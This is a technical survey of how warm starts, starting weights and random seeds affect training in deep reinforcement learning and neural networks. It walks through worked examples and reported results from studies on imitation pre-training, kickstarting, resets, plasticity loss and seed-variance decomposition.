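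Suppose the correct output for $(1,0)$ is 2. The warm start is then wrong by 0.5, while small random weights, with $d$ near 0, are wrong by about 1. If the correct output is 0, the warm start is wrong by 2.5 and the random weights are still wrong by about 1. So a warm start helps when earlier training has brought whatever the new data leave undetermined closer to the right answer than random weights would. Agreement between warm-started runs is not evidence of this, because they would also agree on a wrong answer.

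A warm start also changes the first data an agent collects. In the corridor with 20 junctions, a policy that has already learned to turn correctly 90% of the time needs about eight episodes instead of a million to find its first reward.

### Copying a demonstrator

One way to get such a policy is to train the network to imitate a person by predicting what they did in each situation. Reinforcement learning then continues from those weights. De la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2017) tested this on a small scale in *Pre-training Neural Networks with Human Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using recordings of a non-expert playing three Atari games. Five rounds per game, each at most five minutes long, gave between 10,000 and 11,300 screen images, each paired with the player's action. They trained a network to predict those actions and copied its weights into two kinds of agent.

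Learning was faster in five of the six combinations of game and algorithm. With deep Q-learning, the average reward over training rose in all three games, though the gain in Beamrider was too small to rule out chance. For comparison, a randomly initialised agent was also trained on the recordings, placed in its replay buffer, before play began. This raised the average reward in Beamrider slightly, from 4,894 to 5,120, but did not help in Pong or Freeway. The imitation training therefore seems to have mattered more than access to the recordings.

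The exploration schedule can undo part of the benefit of a warm start. Deep Q-learning normally begins with entirely random actions and reduces their share over a million steps, so the copied weights don't affect the first data the agent collects. When de la Cruz and colleagues added extra Q-learning on the recordings after imitation, the agents improved less than expected in two games. Starting with 10% random actions instead of 100% removed this shortfall.

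### From a fixed dataset to live experience

Offline reinforcement learning trains an actor and a critic on a stored dataset without taking new actions. This leaves no way to check the critic's estimates, so many offline methods give low values to actions the data do not cover. This pessimism can cause problems when the agent starts to act.

Suppose moving from situation A to situation B gives no reward, and B's true value is 10. The dataset hardly covers B, so the pessimistic critic estimates its value at 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the critic's training target for A is then 1.98 instead of 9.9. Updates lower a previously accurate estimate for A towards 1.98, and the estimates for situations that lead to A then fall too. An actor trained on these estimates learns to avoid a good route.

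In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) found such a downward spiral when they discarded the offline dataset at the start of online training. On a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of two standard methods fell to nearly zero and never recovered. A third method, designed for this transition, recovered but hardly improved on its pre-trained level. Zhou and colleagues call a temporary drop "unlearning" and a practically permanent one "forgetting".

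Their own method, WSRL (warm-start reinforcement learning), works as follows:

1. Copy the pre-trained actor and critic.
2. Let the actor collect 5,000 steps of experience without updating either network.
3. Train both networks on this and later experience with a version of soft actor-critic, without the pessimism or the offline data.

TD3 starts with random actions so that the starting policy does not affect the first data. WSRL instead collects 5,000 steps with the starting policy, so that the first updates can use many examples of that policy's actions and their results. Without these steps, agents did worse or varied much more between runs in three environments. Replacing them with 5,000 records from the offline dataset also gave worse results, which suggests that the data have to come from the policy that is about to learn.

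WSRL agents also lost performance at first, but they recovered quickly. During the drop, their policies stayed close to the pre-trained one in the situations that mattered for the task, so their behaviour still reflected the chosen start. Copying the policy was crucial on the kitchen tasks, while copying the critic helped most in maze tasks, where the offline data covered more of the environment.

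Zhou and colleagues also taught a robot arm to fit a block with pegs into a box. The pre-trained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of learning, it succeeded in all 20. A strong alternative that started from random weights, with the same earlier data in its buffer, had no successes after 50 minutes. These results come from only one task on one robot.

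### Learning from an earlier agent

Copying weights requires the new agent to have the same network design as the old one. In kickstarting, which Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, the new agent (the student) starts with its own weights and learns partly from the old agent's action probabilities. The training loss at update $k$ is

$$L_k = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda_k\, H(\pi_T, \pi_S),$$

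where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the student's probabilities $\pi_S$ match those of the teacher, $\pi_T$. The weight $\lambda_k$ determines how strongly the teacher counts.

If $\lambda_k$ never falls, the student keeps some of the teacher's mistakes permanently. Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0, and the teacher takes the better one 60% of the time. If the student's loss is the cross-entropy term minus its average reward, then with $\lambda_k = 1$ it settles on taking the better action 77% of the time (a probability of $\sqrt{0.6}$). With $\lambda_k = 0.1$ it reaches 96%, and it reaches 100% only when $\lambda_k = 0$.

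Schmitt and colleagues found the same pattern on 30 tasks in simulated 3D environments. The students were larger than the teacher, a small network with a final score of 39.7 on a scale where 100 is human level.

| Weight on the teacher | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
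| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.2 | 50.3 |

After a billion frames, all three kickstarted students were ahead of the one with no teacher. By the end, the student with a constant teacher weight was far behind it. The last row shows that withdrawing the teacher slowly can also leave a student worse off than having no teacher.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to withdraw the teacher completely. For each of ten Atari games, the teacher was a deep Q-learning agent trained on 400 million frames. The student had 10 million frames and no teacher after the first 6 million. Several existing methods, including kickstarting, lost performance when the teacher's influence ended. A new method, QDagger, trains the student first on the teacher's stored data and then on the student's own data, with an imitation term that fades. It beat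 the teacher in 75% of runs, while a student without a teacher typically reached about 39% of the teacher's score.

Agarwal and colleagues trained the same kind of student from two teachers that had similar scores but different training histories. The students performed differently, which suggests that a student inherits features of its teacher's behaviour that the teacher's score doesn't measure. They warn that biases and undesirable traits could pass from one agent to the next in this way.

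How long the advantage lasts depends on the task. On a simulated running humanoid, reincarnated agents were ahead for the first 10 million steps and then converged to about the same score as agents trained from scratch. On a balloon navigation task, one reincarnated agent surpassed the teacher, but no agent trained from scratch matched the teacher within the limit of 50,000 episodes.

### Starting weights found by meta-learning

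Earlier training usually aims to solve some task, and its weights happen to be useful later. Meta-learning instead searches for starting weights from which a network can learn new tasks quickly. The version that Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, used takes one training step from the starting weights $\theta$ on each practice task $\tau$,

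$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \odot \nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta),$$

and then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss of $\theta'$ on new examples from the same task. The method also learns $\alpha$, a separate step size for every weight, so its results show the effect of starting weights and step sizes together.

Bencomo and colleagues asked how far good starting weights can make up for an unsuitable architecture. They meta-trained 430 models of four common types and compared them with models that started from random weights. In one test, the models had to recognise 20 handwritten characters from five examples of each, where random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

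| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Meta-learned start, 1 step |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (designed for images) | 73.6% | 94.9% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% |
| Multilayer perceptron (plain layered network) | 28.5% | 75.3% |
| LSTM (designed for sequences) | 8.3% | 26.0% |

The gap between the convolutional network and the transformer shrank from 62 percentage points to 5. But the LSTM with a meta-learned start still did far worse than the convolutional network with a random start. The architecture also mattered more when the practice tasks were less varied. When meta-training used only ancient alphabets, the convolutional network reached 89.8% and the transformer 55.4%.

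The meta-learned start hurt performance on tasks very unlike the practice tasks. In a test of modular arithmetic, the models had to infer a function such as "the remainder after division by 7" from examples. After practice with divisors from 1 to 20, their average squared error was below 0.3 on those divisors but above 50 on divisors from 21 to 40. Every architecture did worse on these larger divisors than it did after ten training steps from random weights. One LSTM kept producing curves like those of the small divisors although the examples clearly followed a different one. This is the bad case of the two-weight model, in which the chosen start builds in a strong but wrong assumption. None of these tests involved an agent that gathers its own data.

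### When the earlier data come from the same task

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested warm starts on image classifiers when the new data included all the earlier data. They trained one network on half of the training images until it stopped improving, then on all of them, and compared it with a network trained on all the images from a random start.

| Network, image set and optimiser | Random start | Warm start |
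|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN (house numbers), Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10, SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |

The figures are accuracies on images held back from training. The warm-started networks fitted their training images just as well, so training accuracy did not show the damage. Even a few epochs on half the images reduced the final accuracy. Logistic regression, whose loss has no separate minima, lost little accuracy.

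Only some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap. Those runs took about as long as training from scratch, and their final weights had little correlation with the warm-start weights.

Ash and Adams found a better compromise, called shrink and perturb. Before each new round of training, every weight changes to

$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta + p, \qquad p \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),$$

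with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 without noise is an ordinary warm start, and a value of 0 is a random one.

Shrinking keeps most of what the network has learned but makes it less confident. In a three-layer ReLU network with no bias terms and $\lambda = 0.6$, each layer scales its output by 0.6, so the final outputs shrink to $0.6^3$, or 22%, of their size. If the network was 99.3% confident in the right one of two classes, it still picks that class, but with 75% confidence. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the two outputs becomes nearly 40 times larger. Without shrinking, a warm-started network has almost no slope left on the old images, so the new ones dominate its updates. Shrinking lets the old images influence the updates again.

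In an experiment that added 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at a time, shrinking the weights with $\lambda = 0.6$ and adding a little noise matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch in much less time. Repeated shrinking also gradually removes the initial random weights. After five rounds, any part of them that training has not changed falls to 8% of its original size, while new noise takes its place.

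These results are consistent with the usual practice of pre-training on one dataset for use on another. Ash and Adams found that an ordinary warm start often worked better than random weights when the second dataset was small, but often worked worse when it was large. The crossover point was hard to predict, but shrink and perturb did at least as well as the better option on both sides of it.

### Too much training on early experience

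A learning agent is always in the situation that Ash and Adams constructed, because its dataset grows as it trains. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let a soft actor-critic agent collect 100 records on a task where it must make a four-legged body run, updated it 100,000 times on those records, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps. The researchers call the general tendency to overfit early experience the primacy bias.

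A second experiment separated the effect of the weights from that of the data. An agent with nine updates per step performed poorly on the same task. Nikishin and colleagues then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights and the same settings, and the new agent learned quickly. The buffer therefore held enough good information, but the trained weights were a worse starting point for learning than random ones.

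To remedy this, they propose resetting some or all layers at regular intervals while keeping the buffer. They tested this on soft actor-critic, on DrQ, which learns from camera images, and on SPR, which learns to play Atari games from little experience. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results, at the best settings for each method.

| Agent | What the reset replaces | Without resets | With resets |
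|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | Everything, every 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Last 3 of 7 layers, every 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |
| SPR (1 = human level) | Last of 5 layers, every 20,000 steps | 0.380 | 0.478 |

The benefit depends strongly on how often the agent trains on each piece of experience. For soft actor-critic with its default one-step targets, the scores were:

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
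|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, resets lowered the score, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Much of the gain at high update rates comes from agents that were failing without resets. But the best score with resets is also well above the best without them, so resets do more than compensate for a badly chosen update rate.

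Nikishin and colleagues tested whether resetting layers in DrQ helps by replacing unlucky starting weights with better ones. They reset the layers to their original starting values instead of new random ones, and the results were almost identical. The harm therefore came from the course of training rather than the initial random draw, which makes this one of the cleaner demonstrations of path dependence in agents.

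Ordinary penalties on large weights did not work as a substitute. No penalty strength between 0.00001 and 1 let the agent recover after it had trained 100,000 times on its first 100 records.

### What stays in the replay buffer

If an agent's weights are reset but its replay buffer is kept, the next update doesn't start from the old weights, but the buffer still contains actions the old policy chose. Suppose an agent stores all its experience, runs for a million steps and resets all its weights every 200,000. At the last reset, a quarter of the buffer predates the first. If the agent samples the buffer uniformly, about 22% of its training examples in the final fifth of the run come from the first network, which was erased at least 600,000 steps earlier.

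A smaller buffer shortens the influence of data from before a reset but doesn't end it. DrQ keeps only the latest 100,000 records, so all its records from before one reset are gone by the next. But the policy that collected the newer records had learned from the older ones. The original starting weights can therefore influence later policies through the data, even when none of those weights remain.

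Keeping the history also helps an agent recover quickly from a reset. When Nikishin and colleagues emptied DrQ's buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. With the buffer kept, soft actor-critic often recovered within a few thousand steps. On one task with rare rewards, a stuck DrQ agent had reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts but could not learn from them, and resets solved the problem. In the corridor with 20 junctions, an agent that had never reached the reward would have no successful attempts in its buffer, and a reset would only give it another random policy to search with.

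Even a short drop in performance can be unacceptable for an agent in use. *AltNet* (2025) describes an earlier method that addresses this by keeping several networks and resetting only one at a time. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) applies partial resets to agents that must keep learning as their tasks change.

### Loss of plasticity

The primacy bias is one case of a wider problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) measured it by training image classifiers on thousands of similarly difficult tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a linear model or worse.

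They found the same in an agent whose task never changed. A simulated ant trained with PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Most of its network's units had become dormant, meaning they almost never produced an output.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny share of the least-used units at each step. It largely preserved the ability to learn in both settings, though for the ant it also needed a small penalty on large weights. They conclude that lasting learning needs a constant supply of randomness, but their classifier results make this less certain, because a penalty on large weights, with no added randomness, kept performance rising over at least 5,000 tasks.

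Researchers still disagree about what causes plasticity loss. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists dead units, growing weights and less varied features as separate mechanisms that need not occur together, and *AltNet* says the precise cause is unknown. Recent work also considers plasticity in other settings. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes refitting an offline policy for online learning, and *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies environments that respond at random.

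### Pulling weights back towards their start

If random starting weights are good for learning, another option is to keep the network near them. Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, proposed a penalty called L2 Init:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{train}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta_0$ are the starting weights. A weight that the current task needs can still move away from its starting value. When the task stops depending on it, the penalty pulls it back.

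L2 Init can work better than decay towards zero because it can revive a dead ReLU unit. Suppose a unit outputs $\max(0,\ wx+b)$ for inputs $x$ between 0 and 1. It started at $w=1$, $b=0$, and training has moved it to $w=2$, $b=-3$. Then $wx+b$ is negative for every input, so the output and the slope of the training loss with respect to $w$ and $b$ are zero. Weight decay multiplies $w$ and $b$ by the same factor, so $wx+b$ stays negative and the unit stays dead. L2 Init moves $w$ back towards 1 and $b$ back towards 0. Once they are more than halfway there, the unit responds to the largest inputs and can learn again.

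On five sequences of image classification tasks, L2 Init preserved the ability to learn more consistently than the other methods Kumar and colleagues tested, including continual backpropagation and shrink and perturb. A version that pulled the weights towards random values instead of their fixed starting values did worse. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) applied the penalty to the problem Ash and Adams posed. A network trained on 70 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, then continued with all 100. L2 Init sped up this continued training more than it did training from scratch, and it worked better than ordinary weight decay.

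L2 Init pulls each network towards its own random starting weights, so two seeds will keep more of their initial differences. Other penalties preserve only general properties of the starting weights. *Plasticine* (2025) describes one that keeps the rows of each weight matrix nearly perpendicular and equal in length, as in orthogonal initialisation. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains another, which sorts the starting and current weights by size before comparing them. If two weights started at 0.1 and 0.9 and are now 0.9 and 0.1, L2 Init gives a penalty of $1.28\lambda$, but the sorted version gives none. The sorted version preserves the initial spread of sizes while letting training change which weight has which size.

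## Separating the starting weights from other randomness

When Nikishin and colleagues reset layers of the DrQ agent, restoring the original random weights worked as well as drawing new ones, so the particular weights drawn seem to have mattered little for that agent's score. To measure how much the starting weights matter for any agent, a researcher has to separate their effect from that of everything else that differs between two runs.

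### Splitting the variance

Let $Y$ be the outcome of a run, such as its final score, and let $S$ be its starting weights. The variance of $Y$, its average squared distance from the mean, splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}\bigl(E[Y \mid S]\bigr) + E\bigl[\text{Var}(Y \mid S)\bigr].$$

$E[Y \mid S]$ is the average outcome of many runs that start from the weights $S$ while all other randomness varies. The between-start variance, $\text{Var}(E[Y \mid S])$, measures how much this average changes with the starting weights. The within-start variance, $E[\text{Var}(Y \mid S)]$, is the variance among runs from the same starting weights, averaged over starting weights.

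Suppose half of all starting weights lead to a score of 600 or 800 with equal chance, and the other half lead to 300 or 500 with equal chance. The averages for the two halves are 700 and 400, each 150 away from the overall mean of 550, so the between-start variance is $150^2 = 22{,}500$. Each run scores 100 above or below the average for its start, so the within-start variance is $100^2 = 10{,}000$. The starting weights account for 22,500 of the total variance of 32,500, or 69%.

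Estimating this share doesn't require many runs from every start. It is enough to train two runs from each of many starts and draw everything else independently. Whatever the two scores $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ then have in common must come from the start, so

$$\text{Corr}(Y_1, Y_2) = \frac{\text{Var}(E[Y \mid S])}{\text{Var}(Y)}.$$

In the example the correlation is 0.69. It would be 1 if the start determined the score completely, and 0 if every start had the same average score.

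### Runs that share a start

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, ran this test on DrQ-v2, an actor-critic agent that controls simulated bodies from camera images. They chose the five tasks on which its scores varied most between runs, relative to the average score. On one task, which requires a two-legged body to walk, most of the 40 runs learned well, but several had made no progress after 500 episodes, and most of those never improved in the remaining 500.

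Bjorck and colleagues tested two obvious possible causes of the differences between runs: the starting weights and the random actions that supply the agent's first experience. For each task, they drew ten combinations of the two and trained a pair of runs from each, with independent randomness in everything else. They calculated the correlation between the paired scores at each point in training and averaged it over the run. The average was close to zero on all five tasks.

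With only ten pairs, the estimated correlation would fall between −0.63 and 0.63 in 95% of experiments even if the true correlation were zero. Pooling five tasks narrows that range to roughly ±0.3. Averaging over the run narrows it only slightly further, because a run that scores badly at one point usually scores badly soon afterwards. The result is good evidence that the starting weights don't account for most of the variance in scores on these tasks, but they could still account for a tenth or a fifth of it. The result also applies only to scores, and two runs could inherit a similar way of walking from their shared starting weights without scoring similarly.

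In a related experiment, Bjorck and colleagues took the image-processing layers from a successful run and used them as the starting weights of those layers in ten new runs per task. The standard deviation of scores across runs, averaged over the five tasks, fell only slightly, from 181 to 174. On the walking task it rose from 350 to 429.

### What made the runs fail

The failed runs had a different problem. The actor passes its raw output $z$ through tanh to keep each action between −1 and 1, and training multiplies every update to the actor by the slope of tanh, $1 - \tanh^2(z)$. The slope is 0.75 for an action of 0.5 but only 0.02 for an action of 0.99, so an actor that pushes its motors to the limit learns almost nothing.

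In the failed walking runs, the average action stayed near the limit throughout training. The successful runs also began near the limit but later moved away from it. This would explain why the starting weights did not predict failure, because nearly all of them led to actions near the limit and later chance events determined which runs moved away.

Bjorck and colleagues tried several remedies, running each one ten times on each task. The table shows averages over the five tasks, except in the last column.

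| Change to the agent | Score | Standard deviation | Standard deviation, walking task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 404.8 | 181.0 | 350.1 |
| Starting weights of the last layers 100 times smaller | 278.5 | 199.3 | 444.0 |
| Learning-rate warm-up | 384.1 | 168.5 | 423.4 |
| Penalty on large raw outputs | 468.4 | 100.3 | 15.4 |
| Inputs to the last layers scaled to length 1 | 568.2 | 92.3 | 7.0 |

Andrychowicz and colleagues recommended smaller initial weights in the last layer for PPO, but here they lowered the score. One likely reason is that small initial weights limit the raw outputs only until training enlarges the weights, whereas scaling the inputs to the last layer limits the outputs throughout the run.

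Bjorck and colleagues then combined three changes and tested the result on 21 tasks, 16 of which they had not used to choose the changes. The average standard deviation fell by more than half. Two further changes, aimed at tasks with rare rewards, brought the reduction to more than threefold, and average scores rose. Much of the spread between seeds therefore came from a fault in the agent that an engineer could fix without looking for better starting weights. The experiments cover one agent and one collection of tasks, so other agents may need different fixes.

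### Varying one source at a time

Nagarajan and colleagues instead varied one source of randomness at a time and measured how far the results spread. For each source, they trained five deep Q-learning agents on the Atari game Breakout for 20 million steps, then tested each agent over 100 episodes without random exploration.

| What differed between the five runs | Average final score | Standard deviation | Relative to the average |
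|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| Sampled batches | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Random events in the game | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |
| Starting weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |

The agents with random events scored much lower because their version of the game sometimes repeated their previous action.

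Starting weights produced the largest spread, but five runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is about 28 to 136 for the starting weights and 13 to 61 for exploration. Nagarajan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. The ranking also depends on the score used. When they took each run's best result instead of its last, the sampled batches gave a standard deviation of 33.0 and the starting weights 31.0, largely because one agent in the batch group had briefly scored over 200.

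The rounding result is perhaps the most informative. Those five agents had the same starting weights and the same random numbers, and differed only in the last digits of their arithmetic. They had identical experiences for tens of thousands of steps, until one chose a different action. From then on, their data differed too.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* compared two groups of five TRPO runs on the running task HalfCheetah, varying several sources of randomness at once. The groups' averages differed significantly by a standard statistical test. If single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/5}$, or about $0.63\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 1,000 points, a gap of 600 between identical methods would be ordinary.

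### When the start matters only in combination

The two experiments measured different quantities, so a correlation near zero and a spread of 44% need not contradict each other. The experiments also used different agents and tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

Suppose a run succeeds only if two coin flips match. The starting weights fix one flip, and all other randomness fixes the other.

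| | Other randomness: heads | Other randomness: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Start: heads | succeeds | fails |
| Start: tails | fails | succeeds |

Runs succeed half the time whether they start from heads or tails, so knowing the start doesn't help predict the result, and two runs that share only their start have uncorrelated results. Yet switching the start from heads to tails always changes the result if all other randomness stays fixed.

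To include such cases, we can split the variance into three parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{start}} + V_{\text{rest}} + V_{\text{joint}}.$$

$V_{\text{start}}$ is the between-start variance defined earlier, $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the same quantity for all other randomness, and $V_{\text{joint}}$ is the part that depends on the combination of the two. In the coin example, $V_{\text{joint}}$ is the whole variance. Bjorck and colleagues' paired runs estimate the share of $V_{\text{start}}$ alone, while runs that differ only in their starting weights, like those on Breakout, vary on average by $V_{\text{start}} + V_{\text{joint}}$, so the two results can both be right.

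Two experiments outside reinforcement learning suggest how large the joint part can be. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained language models with 300 million weights and varied the starting weights, the order of the data, or both. *The FID Lottery* (2026) did the same for an image generator, whose training also adds random noise to the images, and scored the results with FID, a standard measure of image quality. The table gives each variance as a share of the variance when everything changes.

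| What differed between runs | Language model (loss) | Image generator (FID) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 100% |
| Starting weights only | 86% | 45% |
| Data order only | 77% | 25% |
| Training noise only | not applicable | 59% |

If the sources acted separately, the shares in each column would add up to 100%. For the language model they add up to 163%, because both experiments include the joint part. The extra 63% is $V_{\text{joint}}$, which leaves 23% for the starting weights alone and 14% for the data order alone. So changing only the starting weights produces 86% of the full variance, but two models that share their starting weights and see the data in different orders should have losses that correlate at only about 0.23. These figures are very rough because there were five models per condition.

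The shares for the image generator add up to 129%, which points to a smaller joint part. Its developers also retrained it 24 times with every seed fixed, so that only rounding differed. The standard deviation of the measured quality was 0.047, compared with 0.438 when everything changed. Rounding errors therefore had almost no effect on quality here, although they noticeably spread the Breakout scores.

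How much the starting weights matter also depends on what one measures. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examined which kinds of text contributed most at each stage of training. Runs that differed only in their starting weights went through the same broad stages at similar times. Data order may have mattered somewhat more than the starting weights.

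### Noise in the score itself

Two runs from the same start can also appear unrelated because the score is a poor measurement. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured this for agents that search a small grid for a red ball and see only the cells in front of them. It trained two network designs, one with memory and one without, from 30 seeds each. It then tested every trained network three more times on the same 64 maps, with new random draws for the agent's actions.

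Success rates from two tests of the same network correlated at 0.81 for the design with memory and 0.70 for the one without. Paired runs could not have correlated more strongly than this, even if the starting weights had determined every final weight. A yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task was much less reliable. Repeating the tests changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with memory, and test noise accounted for 76% of its variance. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two designs would take about 11 pairs of runs using the success rate, but 93 using the verdict.

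In this study the same seed sets the starting weights, the order of the training maps and the exploratory actions, so the results don't isolate the effect of the starting weights. Bjorck and colleagues checked that test noise was small compared with the differences between their runs, so it can't explain their result.

Another source of noise is when training stops. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied how a policy's return depends on its weights, a relationship they call the return landscape. They collected 600 policies from TD3, soft actor-critic and PPO, at ten points in each of 60 runs. They made 1,000 copies of each policy, updated each copy once on a different batch of data, and tested every result with no randomness in the policy or the environment.

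For some policies, up to about 10% of these updates cut the return to less than half its usual value. The updated robot usually moved as well as before until it made one misstep, then fell or got stuck. Policies with neighbouring weights can therefore have very different returns.

If a policy earns 4,000 after 90% of possible final updates and 1,000 after the other 10%, the choice of the last batch alone gives its final score a standard deviation of 900. Averaging each run's score over several late checkpoints would reduce this noise. Bjorck and colleagues instead calculated a correlation at each point in training and then averaged the correlations, so such noise could have lowered all of them.

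Seeds may matter less when the data are fixed in advance. In *Beyond Success Rates* (2026), agents learned to reach goals from stored datasets, and their success rates typically had a standard deviation between seeds of about 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points. The tasks were also different, so this doesn't show that the fixed data caused the smaller spread.

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), engineers trained a robot arm to imitate people, using five amounts of data. For one method, every model with seed 0 happened to have the same starting weights, whatever the amount of data. Those models had the lowest or joint lowest success rate at four of the five amounts. They succeeded in 19 of 50 attempts, against 27 or 28 for each other seed. This could be a lasting effect of poor starting weights, but the researchers noticed seed 0 only after seeing the results, and they consider the evidence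 weak.

### Loss barriers and reordered units

The loss barrier compares the trained networks themselves, not their scores. For two networks with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ and similar losses, *BUMP* (2026) gives the usual definition:

$$\max_{0 \le t \le 1} L\bigl((1-t)\,\theta_A + t\,\theta_B\bigr) - \tfrac12\bigl(L(\theta_A) + L(\theta_B)\bigr).$$

A small example shows how reordered units alone can create a barrier. A network with two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of $x$ as

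$$\max(0,\ w_1x) + \max(0,\ w_2x)$$

with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$. Swapping the units gives $w_1 = -1$ and $w_2 = 1$, which computes exactly the same function. Halfway between them both weights are zero, and the network outputs 0 for every input. On the inputs 1 and −1, whose correct output is 1, the squared error rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Once we swap the units back, the two networks coincide and the barrier disappears.

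A layer of 64 units has about $10^{89}$ possible orders, so two runs from different random weights have practically no chance of ending with their units in the same order. As *BUMP* describes, Ainsworth and colleagues searched for an order that aligns one network's units with the other's, and connected independently trained networks with almost no loss barrier. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), straight paths of low loss are common between networks whose units have been aligned or that shared the early part of their training.

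Changes other than reordering units can also give a network different weights but the same output. For example, a transformer compares pieces of text by multiplying numbers called queries and keys, so doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights leaves its output unchanged. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses such symmetries to reduce barriers that remain after reordering.

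If a loss barrier remains between two networks after alignment, they may compute different functions, or the search may have missed the right alignment. Some language models do appear to compute different functions. According to *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025), earlier research found that models without a low-loss straight path between them relied on different features of the text and generalised differently.

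Rahn and colleagues applied the same idea to agents, measuring return instead of loss. For each environment, they took 500 pairs of policies from the same run and 500 pairs from different runs, and tested 100 policies along the straight line between each pair. Along the line, return often fell to less than a tenth of the worse policy's return when the pair came from different runs, but rarely when it came from the same run, even if the two policies were hundreds of thousands of updates apart.

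So each run seems to settle early on one family of behaviours and refine it. But Rahn and colleagues didn't align the units, so some of the collapses between runs may come from differences in unit order alone. Policies from the same run share both their starting weights and their training history, and we can't tell from this comparison which of the two accounts for their similarity.

### Changing a single weight

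Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues separated the two by making copies of a partly trained network. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), they used a procedure they call spawn-and-perturb:

1. Train a network for a chosen number of steps, which may be zero.
2. Copy it and change the copy's weights slightly.
3. Train both networks to the end with the same batches in the same order, the same random alterations to the images, and arithmetic that gives identical results every time.
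4. Compare the two finished networks.

Without the change in step 2, the two networks would stay identical, so any difference at the end must come from that change.

In their main experiments, they trained a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10. A change to the copy before training, one ten-thousandth the size of the starting weights, produced a large loss barrier between the finished networks, and so did changing a single weight.

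The same small changes had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. After half of training, only very large changes, about a tenth the size of the starting weights, still produced a barrier. The direction of the change hardly mattered at the start, when random changes and changes in the direction of an extra training step both led to high barriers. Later, random changes had less effect than changes in the training direction.

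Reordering the units did not lower these barriers. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that a better search for reorderings might, but the same kind of search does lower barriers between networks that started from entirely different weights. They also compared the networks' internal signals, using a measure that ignores the order of the units, and found that the signals differed more when the barrier was larger. For these classifiers, averaging the outputs of the two copies gave better accuracy when their internal signals differed more. These results suggest that the copies had learned partly different functions. Even networks with no barrier between them had somewhat different internal signals.

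Neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, as a small gap would in the simplest model of chaos.

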